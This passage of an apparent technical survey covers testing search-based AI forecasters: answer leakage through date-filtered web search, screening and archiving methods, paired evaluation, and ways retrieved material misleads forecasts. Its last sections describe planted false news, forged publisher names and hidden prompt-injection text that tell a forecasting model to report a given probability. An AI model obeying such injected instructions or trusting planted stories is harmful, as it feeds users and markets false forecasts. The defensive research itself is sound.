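These triggers can miss an error that is already in the record, as may have happened with Norges Bank. A developer could have a separate run forecast the question every week or so without seeing the record, and start a new search if its forecast is far from the current one. *FutureSim* partly supports this, since GPT-5.5 found the right answer more often when it started afresh. The fresh forecast should not automatically replace the old one, because GPT-5.5's fresh probabilities were no better overall and forecasts made without memory vary more. Nobody has tested how large a difference should trigger the search.

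## Testing a searching forecaster on past questions without leaking the answers

Developers usually use a backtest to check changes to how a forecaster searches, stops or revises, because a live test can take months. But the questions in a backtest have already resolved, so the web contains their answers. Most backtests rely on a date filter, which is meant to limit search results to pages published before the forecast date. These filters let through a lot of later information.

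### Routes for later information

Most of the leaks that Alur and colleagues found came from pages that had changed after publication. When they asked a search service for the share price of the fashion company Tapestry as of July 2024, its answer included the July 2025 price, taken from a live price box on a financial site. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024 and the forecast date was in November 2021. A date-filtered search returned a missile database first published in 2017, but its editors had kept adding launches until 2023.

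The page around an unchanged article can contain newer text. For the same question, the filter returned a 2016 article that contained no later information, but a box of related articles beside it included one that reported a launch in December 2023.

Dates can also be missing or wrong. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. Only 36.8% of the documents that Tao and colleagues recorded for ForecastGym had a publication date, and 6.7% of those had a date later than the day of recording. Most of these were match previews that carried the date of the match, and a sports site may later replace such a preview with the final score. A strict date filter would therefore discard most legitimate pages and still let through some that contain answers.

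A page can reveal an outcome by what it omits. One question from October 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The filter returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, so a model could infer that the answer was No.

Even if a search returns only old pages, their order can hint at the answer because today's search engine ranks them. Suppose a forecaster in a backtest searches for possible popes in articles from before the May 2025 conclave. Profiles of Robert Prevost may now rank near the top because so many people have read and linked to them since he became pope.

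The model may also know the outcome from its training, and no search filter can remove this knowledge. Alur and colleagues used an older model by default, although Claude Sonnet 4 did well in their tests, because Sonnet 4's training data ran to March 2025 and their earliest questions had forecast dates in January. Paleka and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that the outcomes of a fixed question set eventually enter the training data of new models, so developers have to keep replacing the questions.

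A closed-book run gives a rough check of whether a model already knows the outcomes. The best closed-book model in FABench scored only 5 index points above a constant forecast of 0.5, so none of the models seems to have known many outcomes. The check can easily miss a model that knows only a few. A model that knew 5% of the answers and had a Brier score of 0.25 on the rest would score 0.2375 overall, or 51.3 on the Brier Index, compared with 50 for the constant forecast.

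The choice of questions can favour one answer. FABench includes questions with deadlines up to 184 days after July 1, but Wang and colleagues recorded all the outcomes by mid-September. A question about whether something will happen by the end of the year could therefore be included only if it settled early, which usually means Yes. This favours models that lean towards Yes. The harness for the two GPT-6 models also showed them the real date of the run, so they could in principle have worked out that such a question had already settled, though there is no sign in the scores that either did.

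### What date filters let through

Paleka and colleagues had used individual examples to warn that date filters can fail. El Lahib and colleagues measured how often they do. They wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions and collected about 100 pages per question, with the filter set to exclude anything after the question's opening date. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded each page from 0 (no relevant information from after the opening date) to 4 (the page reveals the answer).

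| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The percentages for questions are less certain than those for pages, because each question is judged by the worst of about 100 pages. If the grader wrongly gave its top grade to one page in 500, it would wrongly mark the answers to about 18% of questions as revealed. On 134 pages that people also graded, the grader gave the same grade 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

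Leakage was more common for older questions. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. Website editors have had longer to update pages about the older questions, so developers should prefer recent questions for testing.

To see how leaks affect accuracy, El Lahib and colleagues had the same model forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 using different groups of pages:

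| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Major leaks and revealed answers | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Revealed answers only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The leaky pages cut the score by more than half, while the clean ones barely improved it. A developer who didn't check for leaks could credit the whole improvement to good searching.

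El Lahib and colleagues chose these 93 questions because each had at least one page that revealed the answer, so they are not typical. They also gave the model only those pages, which a real forecaster might never open. Even so, the effect on a full question set could be large. If scores improved by 0.134 on 41% of questions and stayed the same on the rest, the average would improve by 0.055, more than the roughly 0.03 that FABench's agents gained from search.

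Tao and colleagues could run a more direct test because they had recorded what search services returned while their questions were still open. After 60 of the questions had settled, they repeated two of the original queries for each, with and without the service's date filter. A language model that knew the outcomes looked for later information, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from the filtered results.

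| Service | Questions revealed, unfiltered | Questions revealed, filtered | Leaking results, unfiltered | Leaking results, filtered | Brier score, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serper | 73% | 43% | 32% | 17% | 0.194 |
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 42% | 18% | 0.137 |
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 31% | 27% | 0.080 |

"Revealed" means that the leaking results almost stated the outcome. Exa's filter removed every result dated after the limit, but 61% of its results had no date and passed through. Serper still returned some results dated after the limit. The fourth service, Parallel, has no filter to exclude recent pages.

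Gemini scored 0.224 on the same questions when given Tavily's original recordings, so the leaks in Exa's filtered results made it look almost three times as accurate. The judge also marked the answers to 10% of the questions as revealed in Tavily's recordings, mostly because the decisive fact was already public or because the judge was wrong. The other percentages are therefore probably somewhat too high. Sports and culture made up 44 of the 60 questions, and final scores appear on many sites within minutes. Questions about slower events may leak less.

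### Checking the results after a run

The AIA Forecaster's developers used a second language model to look for leaks after each forecast. This model received the question, the correct answer and the forecaster's reasoning and evidence, and it could run searches to check when information had become public. It flagged 236 of 4,411 search responses.

Alur and colleagues then checked 502 responses by hand:

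| | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 412 |

Four out of five flags were false alarms, and the judge missed 9 of the 25 real leaks. Alur and colleagues used these rates to estimate that 1.65% of all responses contained a leak.

The estimate is probably too low. The judge had flagged 16% of the responses in the hand-checked sample, compared with 5% overall, so the share of leaks it caught in the sample can't be applied directly to the full set. Of the 421 unflagged responses in the sample, 9 (2.1%) leaked. If that rate holds for the other unflagged responses, the judge caught about 47 leaks in the full set and missed about 89, which together make up about 3% of responses.

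A low rate per result can still affect many forecasts. If each result has a 1.65% chance of leaking, independently of the others, a forecast that reads 50 results has a chance of

$$1 - (1 - 0.0165)^{50} \approx 0.56$$

of meeting at least one leak. At a rate of 3%, the chance is 78%. The BTF-2 agents typically received 50 to 300 search snippets per question, and with 300 results even the lower rate makes a leak almost certain.

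Leaks are unlikely to be independent, however. Every search on a share price question may return live prices, while searches about a court ruling may never leak the answer. If all the leaks fell on a tenth of the questions, each result for those questions would have a 16.5% chance of leaking. A forecaster that read 50 results per question would almost certainly see a leak on those questions, so only 10% of its forecasts would be affected. Developers should therefore report both the share of results that leak and the share of questions with at least one leak.

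The leak rate also depends on the model that writes the queries, so a rate measured with one model may not hold for another. In one of Alur and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b appeared to beat every other model, with a Brier score of 0.1076. They investigated and found that 17% of its news queries had leaked and that the leaks affected 57% of the benchmark.

Alur and colleagues tested whether leaks had changed their main forecaster's score. Removing every flagged response moved the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 0.5 on any question with at least five flags moved it to 0.1166. They call the second test a worst case, but it ignores questions with fewer flags and leaks that the judge missed. If the missed leaks resemble the ones the judge caught, their effect was small too. But some comparisons in the same study involve differences of only 0.003 or 0.004, and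 even a few revealed answers could produce a difference that small.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* used four filters during the run. The search engine applied a date limit, and a language model then removed results that seemed to leak the answer. Data tools cut each series off at the forecast date, and the harness blocked the websites that would settle the questions. Each filter catches leaks that another would miss. For example, a date limit on news searches would not stop a share-price tool from returning next month's prices.

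A second model checked the remaining results and flagged 1.5% of them. This is close to the AIA Forecaster's 1.65%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Murphy's may include false alarms and omit missed leaks, while Alur and colleagues tried to correct for both.

### Screening pages before the agent reads them

FABench screens each web page before the agent receives it. The harness downloads the current page and removes menus and advertisements. It replaces Wikipedia articles with their last version from before the forecast date and blocks 14 prediction-market domains. A language model then removes any remaining boxes of related articles and checks whether the rest could have been public by the forecast date. If the timing is unclear, the model can run its own searches, but the agent never receives the results. The harness withholds the whole page if it contains later information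 or its timing remains unclear.

The reviewing model is given neither the question nor the answer, so it can't favour evidence for one outcome. It also can't detect when missing information reveals the answer. If the question is about a war, for example, the model has no basis for flagging a timeline that doesn't mention one.

In the runs that used only the web, the reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. Screening for all the runs cost about \$1,200. To check for mistakes, Wang and colleagues had the same model review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning. The two reviews agreed on 95.7% of the pages, and the second found later information in 14 pages (0.5%) that the first had passed. The true rate of missed leaks may be higher, because a model can make the same mistake twice. If the rate were 0.5% and the misses were independent, an agent that saw 50 screened pages would have a 22% chance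 of seeing a missed leak.

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that is given the question, the correct answer and the forecast date. The filter removes anything that reveals the answer or is dated after the forecast, and keeps pages whose timing is uncertain.

The test of the filter used 61 past questions from FutureX, a live benchmark that scores agents from 0 to 100 and gives harder questions more weight. Five models scored between 47.8 and 69.1 with unfiltered web access. With the filter, each model's score fell by 25 to 37 points, to between 22.8 and 35.0. One question asked for Apple's highest share price on January 23, 2026. GPT-5.4 gave the exact answer, \$249.41, in all three unfiltered runs, but its answers ranged from \$250.90 to \$252.40 with the filter.

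Some of that drop may come from the filter removing legitimate evidence. Chai and colleagues hand-labelled 150 search calls and 150 page visits and found that the filter missed 2 of the 26 search leaks and none of the 41 page leaks, but 14 of the 55 pages it blocked were safe.

One of the blocked pages was a set of Oscar predictions that Variety had published two days before the nominations. A forecaster at the time would have wanted to read it, but it listed the film Bugonia for Best Picture, and the filter treated that prediction as a leak because the film was later nominated.

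Chai and colleagues argue that blocking a safe page only makes the agent search longer, and in this case the agent did find similar predictions elsewhere. But the filter's errors depend on the outcome. Suppose six critics predict that a film will be nominated and four predict that it won't. A filter that hides correct predictions leaves only the four if the film is nominated and only the six if it isn't. Either way, the remaining predictions are wrong, and a model trained in this environment could learn to predict the opposite of what it reads.

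The message that replaces a blocked page can also be a clue. Agentic Time Machine shows the agent a message that access is restricted, so the agent could guess that the page contained the answer. FABench gives the same error message whether it has withheld a page or could not download it.

Keeping pages of uncertain date causes a different problem, since they may contain figures from the wrong day. On a question about the Nikkei index, the filter passed an undated LinkedIn post that quoted another day's closing value. GPT-5.4 copied the figure and was wrong by about 264 points. FABench would have withheld the post if its reviewer could not date it.

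Chai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between the filtered scores and scores on live FutureX questions, which they offer as evidence that the filtered scores are realistic. The 11 runs behind this correlation come from only five forecasting setups, four of which use GPT-5.4. Because correlation measures relative performance, it also would not reveal a leak that raised every score by the same amount.

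### Saving evidence before the outcome

A safer approach is to save the evidence while the answer is still unknown. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman and colleagues, 2025) and its successor, BTF-2, let agents search web pages saved before the questions resolved, so later edits can't leak the answers. Someone has to choose the questions and collect the pages in advance, and an agent can't read a page that nobody saved. Once new models have trained on the outcomes, the developer needs a new set of questions and pages.

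Both benchmarks still use today's Google to rank the saved pages, so later events can affect the order, as in the example of the papal candidates. Wildman and colleagues acknowledge this risk. FABench's archive avoids it by ranking pages with its own index, which uses only text from before the forecast date. The archive also comes from a general crawl of news sites, so developers can write questions for a past date without having planned to collect evidence for them. Its main weakness is that it lacks many company and government pages.

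ForecastGym saves the search results themselves, which preserves the text and the ranking from the day of the search. But nobody can fill gaps in a snapshot later, and 56 of the snapshots had at least one failed search request.

The larger limitation is that the recording covers only the queries someone sent at the time. If an agent sends a new query, the recording has no results for it, and searching now could leak the answer to the forecasting question. Tao and colleagues say that testing new ways of searching requires collecting new data live.

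### Live tests

A live test can't leak the outcome if the event is still undecided when the model forecasts. But a market may stay open for hours after a match has finished, so ForecastGym stops collecting evidence at the question's deadline, the start of the event or the settlement, whichever comes first.

Testing on open markets is slow because the markets take time to close. Alur and colleagues forecast open markets every night for a week in August 2025, and by August 26 only 64 had closed. To get an earlier result, they compared 1,750 forecasts on open markets with the market price. The average squared difference was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without, so search brought the forecasts closer to the market price. This is a useful early sign, but like ForecastBench's scoring of unresolved markets, it penalises a forecaster that correctly disagrees with the traders.

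| Method | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Judging results after the run | A model's review and hand checks | 9 of 25 leaks in the AIA Forecaster's audit |
| Layered filters | Several tools to build and maintain | 1.5% of the kept results still flagged in Murphy's audit |
| Screening without the question or answer | About \$1,200 for FABench, plus lost pages | Telling absences, search rankings and a few late pages |
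| Screening with the answer | A model call for each search or page | Some leaks, and correct predictions that it wrongly removes |
| Frozen web pages | Collection before questions resolve | Pages nobody saved, and ranking leaks if a live engine orders them |
| Recorded search results | About \$130 for ForecastGym | Any query nobody sent |
| Live test | Weeks or months of waiting | Nothing about the outcome, but samples are often small |

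For most developers, the best combination is an archive with its own ranking for everyday tests and a smaller live test to confirm important results. If the agent needs the wider web, screening by date alone is better than screening with the answer. A large difference between the agent's scores on the archive and on the screened web is then a reason to check the search records for leaks.

### A procedure for evaluating search

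The developer should first choose questions that were open on the forecast date, using a rule that ignores their outcomes. The forecast date must be later than the training cutoff of every model in the test. Scoring should start only after every question's deadline has passed, so that the set doesn't favour events that happened early. The prompt and the harness should both give the forecast date as the current date.

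The same model should then answer every question with and without search. If the questions have market prices, the search and no-search setups should each run once with the price in the prompt and once without it, which makes four conditions. When the prompt omits the price, the harness must also remove it from search results.

The comparison should be paired, meaning that it uses the difference between two scores on the same question. Murphy found that differences in difficulty between questions explain 62% of the variation in scores, and pairing removes this part. For question $i$, the improvement from search is

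$$d_i = (p_i^{\text{no search}} - y_i)^2 - (p_i^{\text{search}} - y_i)^2,$$

and the average of $d_i$ is the estimated gain.

Suppose a forecaster is tested with and without search on 300 questions, each version's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and search improves the average by 0.03. If each version answered a separate set of 300 questions, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −0.002 to 0.062, so the gain could be due to chance. If both answer the same questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.62, the interval narrows to about 0.010 to 0.050. Separate sets would each need more than two and a half times as many questions to give the same precision.

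A bootstrap can calculate the interval without assuming a particular distribution. The developer draws 300 questions at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and averages their $d_i$. After 5,000 such draws, the interval spans the middle 95% of the averages. Related questions, such as five forecasts on one election, should stay together in each draw because they are not independent tests.

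Each question's score should be an average over several runs because, as Alur and colleagues note, resampling only the questions misses the variation between runs. If either version of the model declines some questions, the comparison should use only those that both versions answered, and the report should give the number of refusals separately. Otherwise, a version could improve its average by skipping hard questions.

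The harness should save every query, result and page exactly as the agent saw it. To check for leaks, a person should then read a random sample of the flagged results and another of the unflagged ones. The developer should multiply the leak rate in each sample by the number of results in that group, as in the corrected estimate for the AIA Forecaster. The developer should also compare the scores with and without the questions that had a leak, for both versions of the forecaster.

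The report should give the average gain and its interval for each price condition, the time per forecast, and the cost of searches, tokens and screening. At 50 cents per searched forecast, running 300 questions three times in each of the two price conditions would cost \$900 before screening. The report should also state the search service, the dates of the runs and the number of leaked questions, so that another developer can tell whether a later difference in results comes from the forecaster or from its evidence.

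## How retrieved material makes forecasts worse

Search improves most forecasts, but it makes some good ones worse. Wang and colleagues sorted the 287 FABench questions by whether the eight models' average Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. Without tools, the average was worse than 0.25 on 117 questions. Searching both the archive and the web improved it to 0.25 or better on 41 of these, but not on the other 76. On 28 of the 76, no model beat a constant 0.5. Of the 170 questions where the average was 0.25 or better without tools, search made it worse than 0.25 on 11.

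These counts depend on a threshold. A question whose score worsened from 0.24 to 0.26 counts as misled, but one whose score worsened from 0.05 to 0.20 does not. Wang and colleagues looked for the causes by reading the full records of eight questions from an earlier run.

### Rumours that outweigh official statements

One question was whether India's space agency would launch Gaganyaan G1, an uncrewed test flight, by September 15. The launch did not happen by then. Every model put the chance at 0.40 or below when it had only the news archive, but four of them gave 0.50 to 0.75 when they had only the web. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 cited a ground station's launch window relayed on social media, and gave it more weight than a newer statement from the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later.

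Wang and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to how specific a report is than to who issued it and when. A ground station may reserve a window for a launch that later slips, so the reserved date could have a likelihood ratio close to 1, even though it looks informative. The programme head's statement pointing to the end of the year should have moved the forecasts much further, because the head of a programme weeks from launch would be unlikely to say that.

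*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* describes a similar error in older models that received up to ten news snippets per question. Without news, a model correctly answered No when asked whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. It switched to Yes after reading headlines that called a rise to 150% likely, although the question required the tariffs to be in force.

In a run's record, this error appears as a large revision based on one unofficial item, even though the agent has also read a newer official one. Adding a second source helped with Gaganyaan. When the models could search both the archive and the web, only the two Qwen models stayed above 0.30.

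Adding more sources does not reliably help, though. Wang and colleagues compared each model's forecast using both sources with its forecasts using each source alone. The combined forecast was the best of the three in 32% of cases and the worst in 32%, about what we would expect from a third run with no better information. A harness could require the agent to note the issuer and date of each item before revising its forecast, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

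Rumours may not explain most of the 11 questions on which retrieved material misled the forecast. Seven of them concern finance, which makes up only 27% of the benchmark, and Wang and colleagues describe none of the seven. A case in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* suggests one possible cause. A model correctly answered No when asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13, 2025, then switched to Yes after reading about record highs and optimistic analysts.

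Suppose an index stands at 6,000 with five trading days left, and its daily changes have a standard deviation of 1%. The chance of it finishing above 6,050 is about 36%, and articles about last week's gains should hardly change that estimate.

### A consensus that was wrong

Search cannot correct a forecast when all the published predictions are wrong in the same direction. Another FABench question was whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than \$56.6 million on its opening weekend. The models gave this a probability of 0.72 to 0.99 in every setting, including without tools. Search returned industry predictions well above the threshold, and the models that also found pessimistic ones treated them as very unlikely. The film took \$43.1 million, less than any published forecast.

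Search gave the models a reason to persist in this error, though it did not cause it. A published prediction is often a single figure, with no indication of how far off such predictions tend to be. Suppose the industry consensus was \$75 million and the errors in past predictions had a standard deviation of 25%. The threshold would then be about one standard deviation below the consensus, and the film would have an 84% chance of exceeding it. If the film fell short, a forecast of 0.84 would get a poor Brier score of 0.71, and a forecast of 0.99 would get a worse one of 0.98.

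The warning sign in a record is a probability near 0 or 1 based only on other people's predictions. When that happens, the agent should search for how accurate those predictions have been.

### True evidence about the wrong event

Search also lowered every model's forecast on whether the US Mint would release a coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness by September 15. With both sources, no model gave a probability above 0.35. In the records that Wang and colleagues checked, the models had read that a gold coin would take months to produce, and they applied this timeline to every Trump coin. The Mint released a \$1 coin before the deadline, on a fast track it had not announced. Closer reading would have shown that the timeline covered only the gold coin, though it would not have revealed the fast track.

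News about something else with the same name can lead a model to the wrong answer. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* describes a model that was asked whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, the model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications that month, and it correctly answered Yes. It answered No after reading news snippets that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, also abbreviated MATS. The prompt had no background paragraph, and one sentence identifying the programme would probably have prevented the error.

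This kind of error is relatively easy to find because the passage the agent cites is not about the subject of the resolution rule. A second model could compare the passage with the rule before the agent revises its forecast, though neither study tried this.

### Facts that the search missed

An agent can also forecast badly because it never receives the decisive fact. In ForecastGym, the models read recorded snapshots of search results. Tao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the outcomes and had it judge whether the evidence in each snapshot pointed towards the outcome.

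| Direction of the evidence | Snapshots | Models' Brier scores | Market's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the outcome | 310 | 0.120 to 0.140 | 0.137 |
| Mixed | 142 | 0.266 to 0.301 | 0.222 |
| Against the outcome | 122 | 0.387 to 0.449 | 0.313 |

Even a well-supported forecast scores badly when the less likely outcome happens, so the poor scores in the last row do not prove that anyone misread the evidence. Comparing the models with the market is more useful. The models matched the market when the evidence pointed to the correct outcome and trailed it when the evidence was mixed or misleading, so traders probably had information that the models lacked.

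Tao and colleagues then examined the 111 snapshots, from 49 questions, in which the models trailed the market by more than 0.1 on the Brier score. The models did slightly better than the market on the remaining snapshots, so these 111 account for more than the whole gap. For each one, the judge looked for a fact that was available at the time and would have improved the forecast. It started with the evidence the models had seen, then checked results that the replay had hidden because they showed market prices, results from other search services, and later results with early enough dates. The judge assigned the cause according to where it first found the fact.

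By this method, missed public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. In most of these cases, either another search service had returned the missing fact, or the model that planned the queries had never looked for it. Other missing facts were in data that search services barely index, as with an album whose first-week sales beat every projection the services returned.

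The Panama Canal question is a clear case of misreading. It required more than 225 transits in a week, and every model had read that the canal's caps allowed at most 226, so only a week at full capacity would have been enough. The market probability was 6%, but three of the four models gave probabilities of 43 to 60%.

### Whether the two diagnoses conflict

Wang and colleagues emphasise how agents weigh and apply evidence, while Tao and colleagues emphasise missing evidence. Part of the difference comes from the tests. FABench's agents could search for a missing fact and open pages, but ForecastGym's models could do neither, so missing evidence should be more common in ForecastGym.

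The two teams also selected failures differently. Tao and colleagues looked only at forecasts that did much worse than the market, which leaves out mistakes that traders shared. Their sample might miss a forecast for a film that opened below every published prediction. Wang and colleagues looked at poor scores whether or not a market had done better. They did not count how often each cause occurred, so eight records cannot show that faulty reasoning is more common than missing information.

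FABench's cases also fit only partly into ForecastGym's categories. The Gaganyaan case would count as misreading, but nobody had published the Mint's fast track or a prediction as low as *Moana*'s actual opening. Tao and colleagues have a separate category for outcomes that no public information pointed to.

ForecastGym's results also call for caution because the judge knew the outcomes. A model that knows the outcome can easily find a fact that seems decisive in hindsight, and the judge had far more material to search outside the forecasting models' evidence than inside it. This would exaggerate the share of missing information, although the judge checked the models' own evidence first, which would have the opposite effect. The judge was also one of the four forecasting models, so it may have overlooked facts that it had misread as a forecaster.

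Other experiments support both explanations. FutureSearch traced most of the variation between runs to research. In the AlphaBet study, about four fifths of the improvement from training came from better use of the same articles. To find the cause of a particular failure, a developer could add the missing fact to the saved evidence and run the forecast again. If the forecast improves substantially, the search caused the failure, but if it barely changes, the model would probably have misused the fact even if the search had found it. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues report such a test.

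### How chatbots miss the news

Commercial chatbots' errors also come mostly from failing to find the right source. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News stories in six languages. The chatbots answered 88% correctly. Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had not found enough relevant material, and in 32.7% it had found a source on the same topic with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source.

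The chatbots were least accurate in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89 to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but English-language reports gave 10 to 12%. All the requests came from servers in the United States, which may have pushed the search results towards English. A forecaster working on events abroad should also search in the local language, and reviewers can check whether it did by reading the queries in its record.

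The questions were about facts that someone had already reported, so the results don't measure forecasting. The study also counts an answer as wrong if it matches a reasonable source that disagrees with the BBC. That strictness suits forecasting, however, because a resolution rule usually names one source. For example, if the rule specifies the first estimate of growth, an agent that uses a revised estimate is using the wrong figure.

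Suzgun and colleagues also inserted false details into questions about real events. Four chatbots that had answered 88 to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly got 19 to 70% of the altered ones right, and GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Forecasting questions seldom contain false premises if someone has checked them, but agents write their own search queries. If a query assumes something that no earlier result supports, the agent could find evidence that seems to confirm the assumption.

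### Confidence after searching

Searching may make a model more confident even when it is wrong. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested a 3-billion-parameter model on factual questions. On the questions in one set that it got wrong in every setup, its average confidence was 0.88 without tools, 0.90 with search, and 0.95 after reinforcement learning had trained it to search. Confidence in wrong answers fell when the model used code on math questions, for example from 0.97 to 0.89 on one set.

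They conclude that noisy search results make models overconfident, while exact feedback from code limits their overconfidence. But the experiment does not separate the effect of the tool from that of the task, because the model used search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics. In mathematics, its confidence in wrong answers was already so high that it could hardly rise.

Xuan and colleagues addressed this by training models with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for misplaced confidence. This cut calibration error by up to 68% while accuracy stayed competitive. Training a forecaster on the Brier score already imposes a similar penalty.

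Evidence on whether search worsens the calibration of forecasting models is mixed. In FABench, search lowered calibration error for seven of the eight models and raised it for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 0.125 to 0.139. Lee and colleagues suggest that distorted confidence may explain why search sometimes made forecasts worse in TimeSeek, but they did not measure this distortion. In ForecastGym, events that Claude Sonnet 5 put at about 5% happened 38% of the time, but this severe overconfidence was not shown to result from the search results.

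The damage is clearer in small models. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a preset pipeline like Halawi and colleagues' on 500 resolved ForecastBench questions, using two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Only 15% of the questions resolved Yes.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 0.159 | 0.183 | 0.33 |
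| Qwen with news | 0.250 | 0.343 | 0.49 |
| Qwen with news, cautious version | 0.184 | 0.242 | 0.39 |
| Hermes, no news | 0.192 | 0.270 | 0.42 |
| Hermes with news | 0.226 | 0.325 | 0.48 |
| Constant 0.15 | 0.127 | | |

News made both models slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but it pushed their forecasts so far towards Yes that their Brier scores got worse. This may be partly because reporters tend to write about things that might happen. They cover signs that a company could fail, but seldom its continued solvency. Even five deliberately balanced articles per question raised Qwen's average forecast by 0.04 and the cautious version's by 0.07.

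The cautious version kept fewer articles and used a prompt with instructions to use base rates and discount speculation. These changes recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the model still did better with no news. Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median improved the ordinary version's score from 0.250 to 0.222. Developers can check for this bias by comparing forecasts with the number of articles used to make them. In Lu and Zhang's runs, the average forecast was 0.20 when the pipeline kept no articles and 0.46 when it kept three to five.

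### Planted news

Lu and Zhang measured deliberate manipulation by having a language model write false news articles that supported a chosen answer, then mixing them with 17.4 million real articles. With one false article per question, 56% of the ordinary Qwen forecaster's low forecasts rose above 50%, and with five, 74% did.

Five balanced articles also pushed 30% of those forecasts above 50%, so the false content accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points. Accuracy still fell sharply when five articles argued against each of the cautious version's original forecasts, with its Brier score worsening from 0.184 to 0.372. In one case, false reports of missing reserves raised the forecast probability from 0.15 to 0.95 that the cryptocurrency company Tether would be insolvent in 2025, which did not happen.

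The pipeline's relevance filter made the problem worse. It rated the false articles 5.8 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.4 for real ones, because the false articles were written for the question. The cautious version, which had the stricter filter, kept at most five articles, of which an average of 3.7 were false. The ordinary version kept at most ten, of which an average of 4.1 were false. The same articles moved forecasts by 0.21 whether their labels named a major news agency or an obscure site.

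Lu and Zhang tested three defences on the ordinary Qwen forecaster:

| Defence | False articles | Average shift | Low forecasts pushed above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Five | +0.215 | 74% |
| List of approved publishers | Five from unknown publishers | −0.004 | 14% |
| List of approved publishers | Five with forged publisher names | +0.213 | 77% |
| Separate forecast per article, then the median | One | +0.028 | 18% |
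| Separate forecast per article, then the median | Five | +0.132 | 52% |
| Filter for predictable, machine-like text | Five | About 0 | Removed every false article |
| Filter for predictable, machine-like text | Five in less predictable prose | +0.174 | 67% |

The publisher list failed because the pipeline relied on a label that an attacker could write. A harness that downloads pages itself can check which website supplied them. This makes forgery harder, although a lookalike site may still pass a careless check. The median works only while false articles are a minority. An attacker can also deliberately cause double counting by planting several articles that look like independent confirmation.

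In a run's log, a planted story may appear as a dramatic claim that several unfamiliar sites repeat but no official source or major outlet reports. An agent could search for confirmation before revising its forecast, but Lu and Zhang's pipeline could not. Their models were also far weaker than those in FABench, so the results show that the attack can work on a forecaster but not how often it would succeed against a current agent. Lu and Zhang also mention an earlier test, covering only five cases, in which FutureX's developers gave research agents a link to a fake news page.

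Bettors have a motive to plant web pages with false stories, because they could profit on contracts they hold if automated forecasters traded on those stories. Lu and Zhang argue that prediction markets create this incentive, but they do not document anyone acting on it.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that restricting search to vetted sources reduces the risk from fabricated evidence but may make the evidence less timely. One compromise is to let an agent read any site but require confirmation from a vetted source before a new claim can change the forecast by more than a few points. This requirement would slow the agent's response to real news that breaks on a small site.

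### Hidden instructions and fake trust signals

A page can also contain instructions for the model, such as to report a certain probability or ignore other sources. These may be in text that human visitors cannot see. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because the harness adds the page to the same stream of text as the developer's instructions. Lu and Zhang did not test prompt injection, because their articles contained only false news.

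As a basic precaution, FABench instructs the model that screens web pages to treat their text as untrusted data and never as instructions. Wang and colleagues do not report testing whether the model follows this rule. A developer who suspects an injection should search the saved pages for text addressed to the model, and check whether the agent abruptly stopped searching or gave a probability that its evidence does not explain. Rerunning the final forecast without the suspect page would show how much that page affected it.

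The closest evidence on fake trust signals comes from web agents outside forecasting. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested agents on reconstructed scam websites, where the danger was that an agent would make a payment. When researchers explicitly asked for an assessment, every model pointed to a fake trust signal, such as invented reviews, on nearly all the sites, but the models explained how the scam worked on only a third to a half of them.

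In *ScamWorld*, general warnings did not reliably make the agents safer. Telling three of the models that their payments were real turned 77 failures into detections, but it also turned 61 detections into failures. A forecasting harness might therefore do better to prompt the agent to assess each important source separately than to tell it to be careful, though the paper did not test forecasters.

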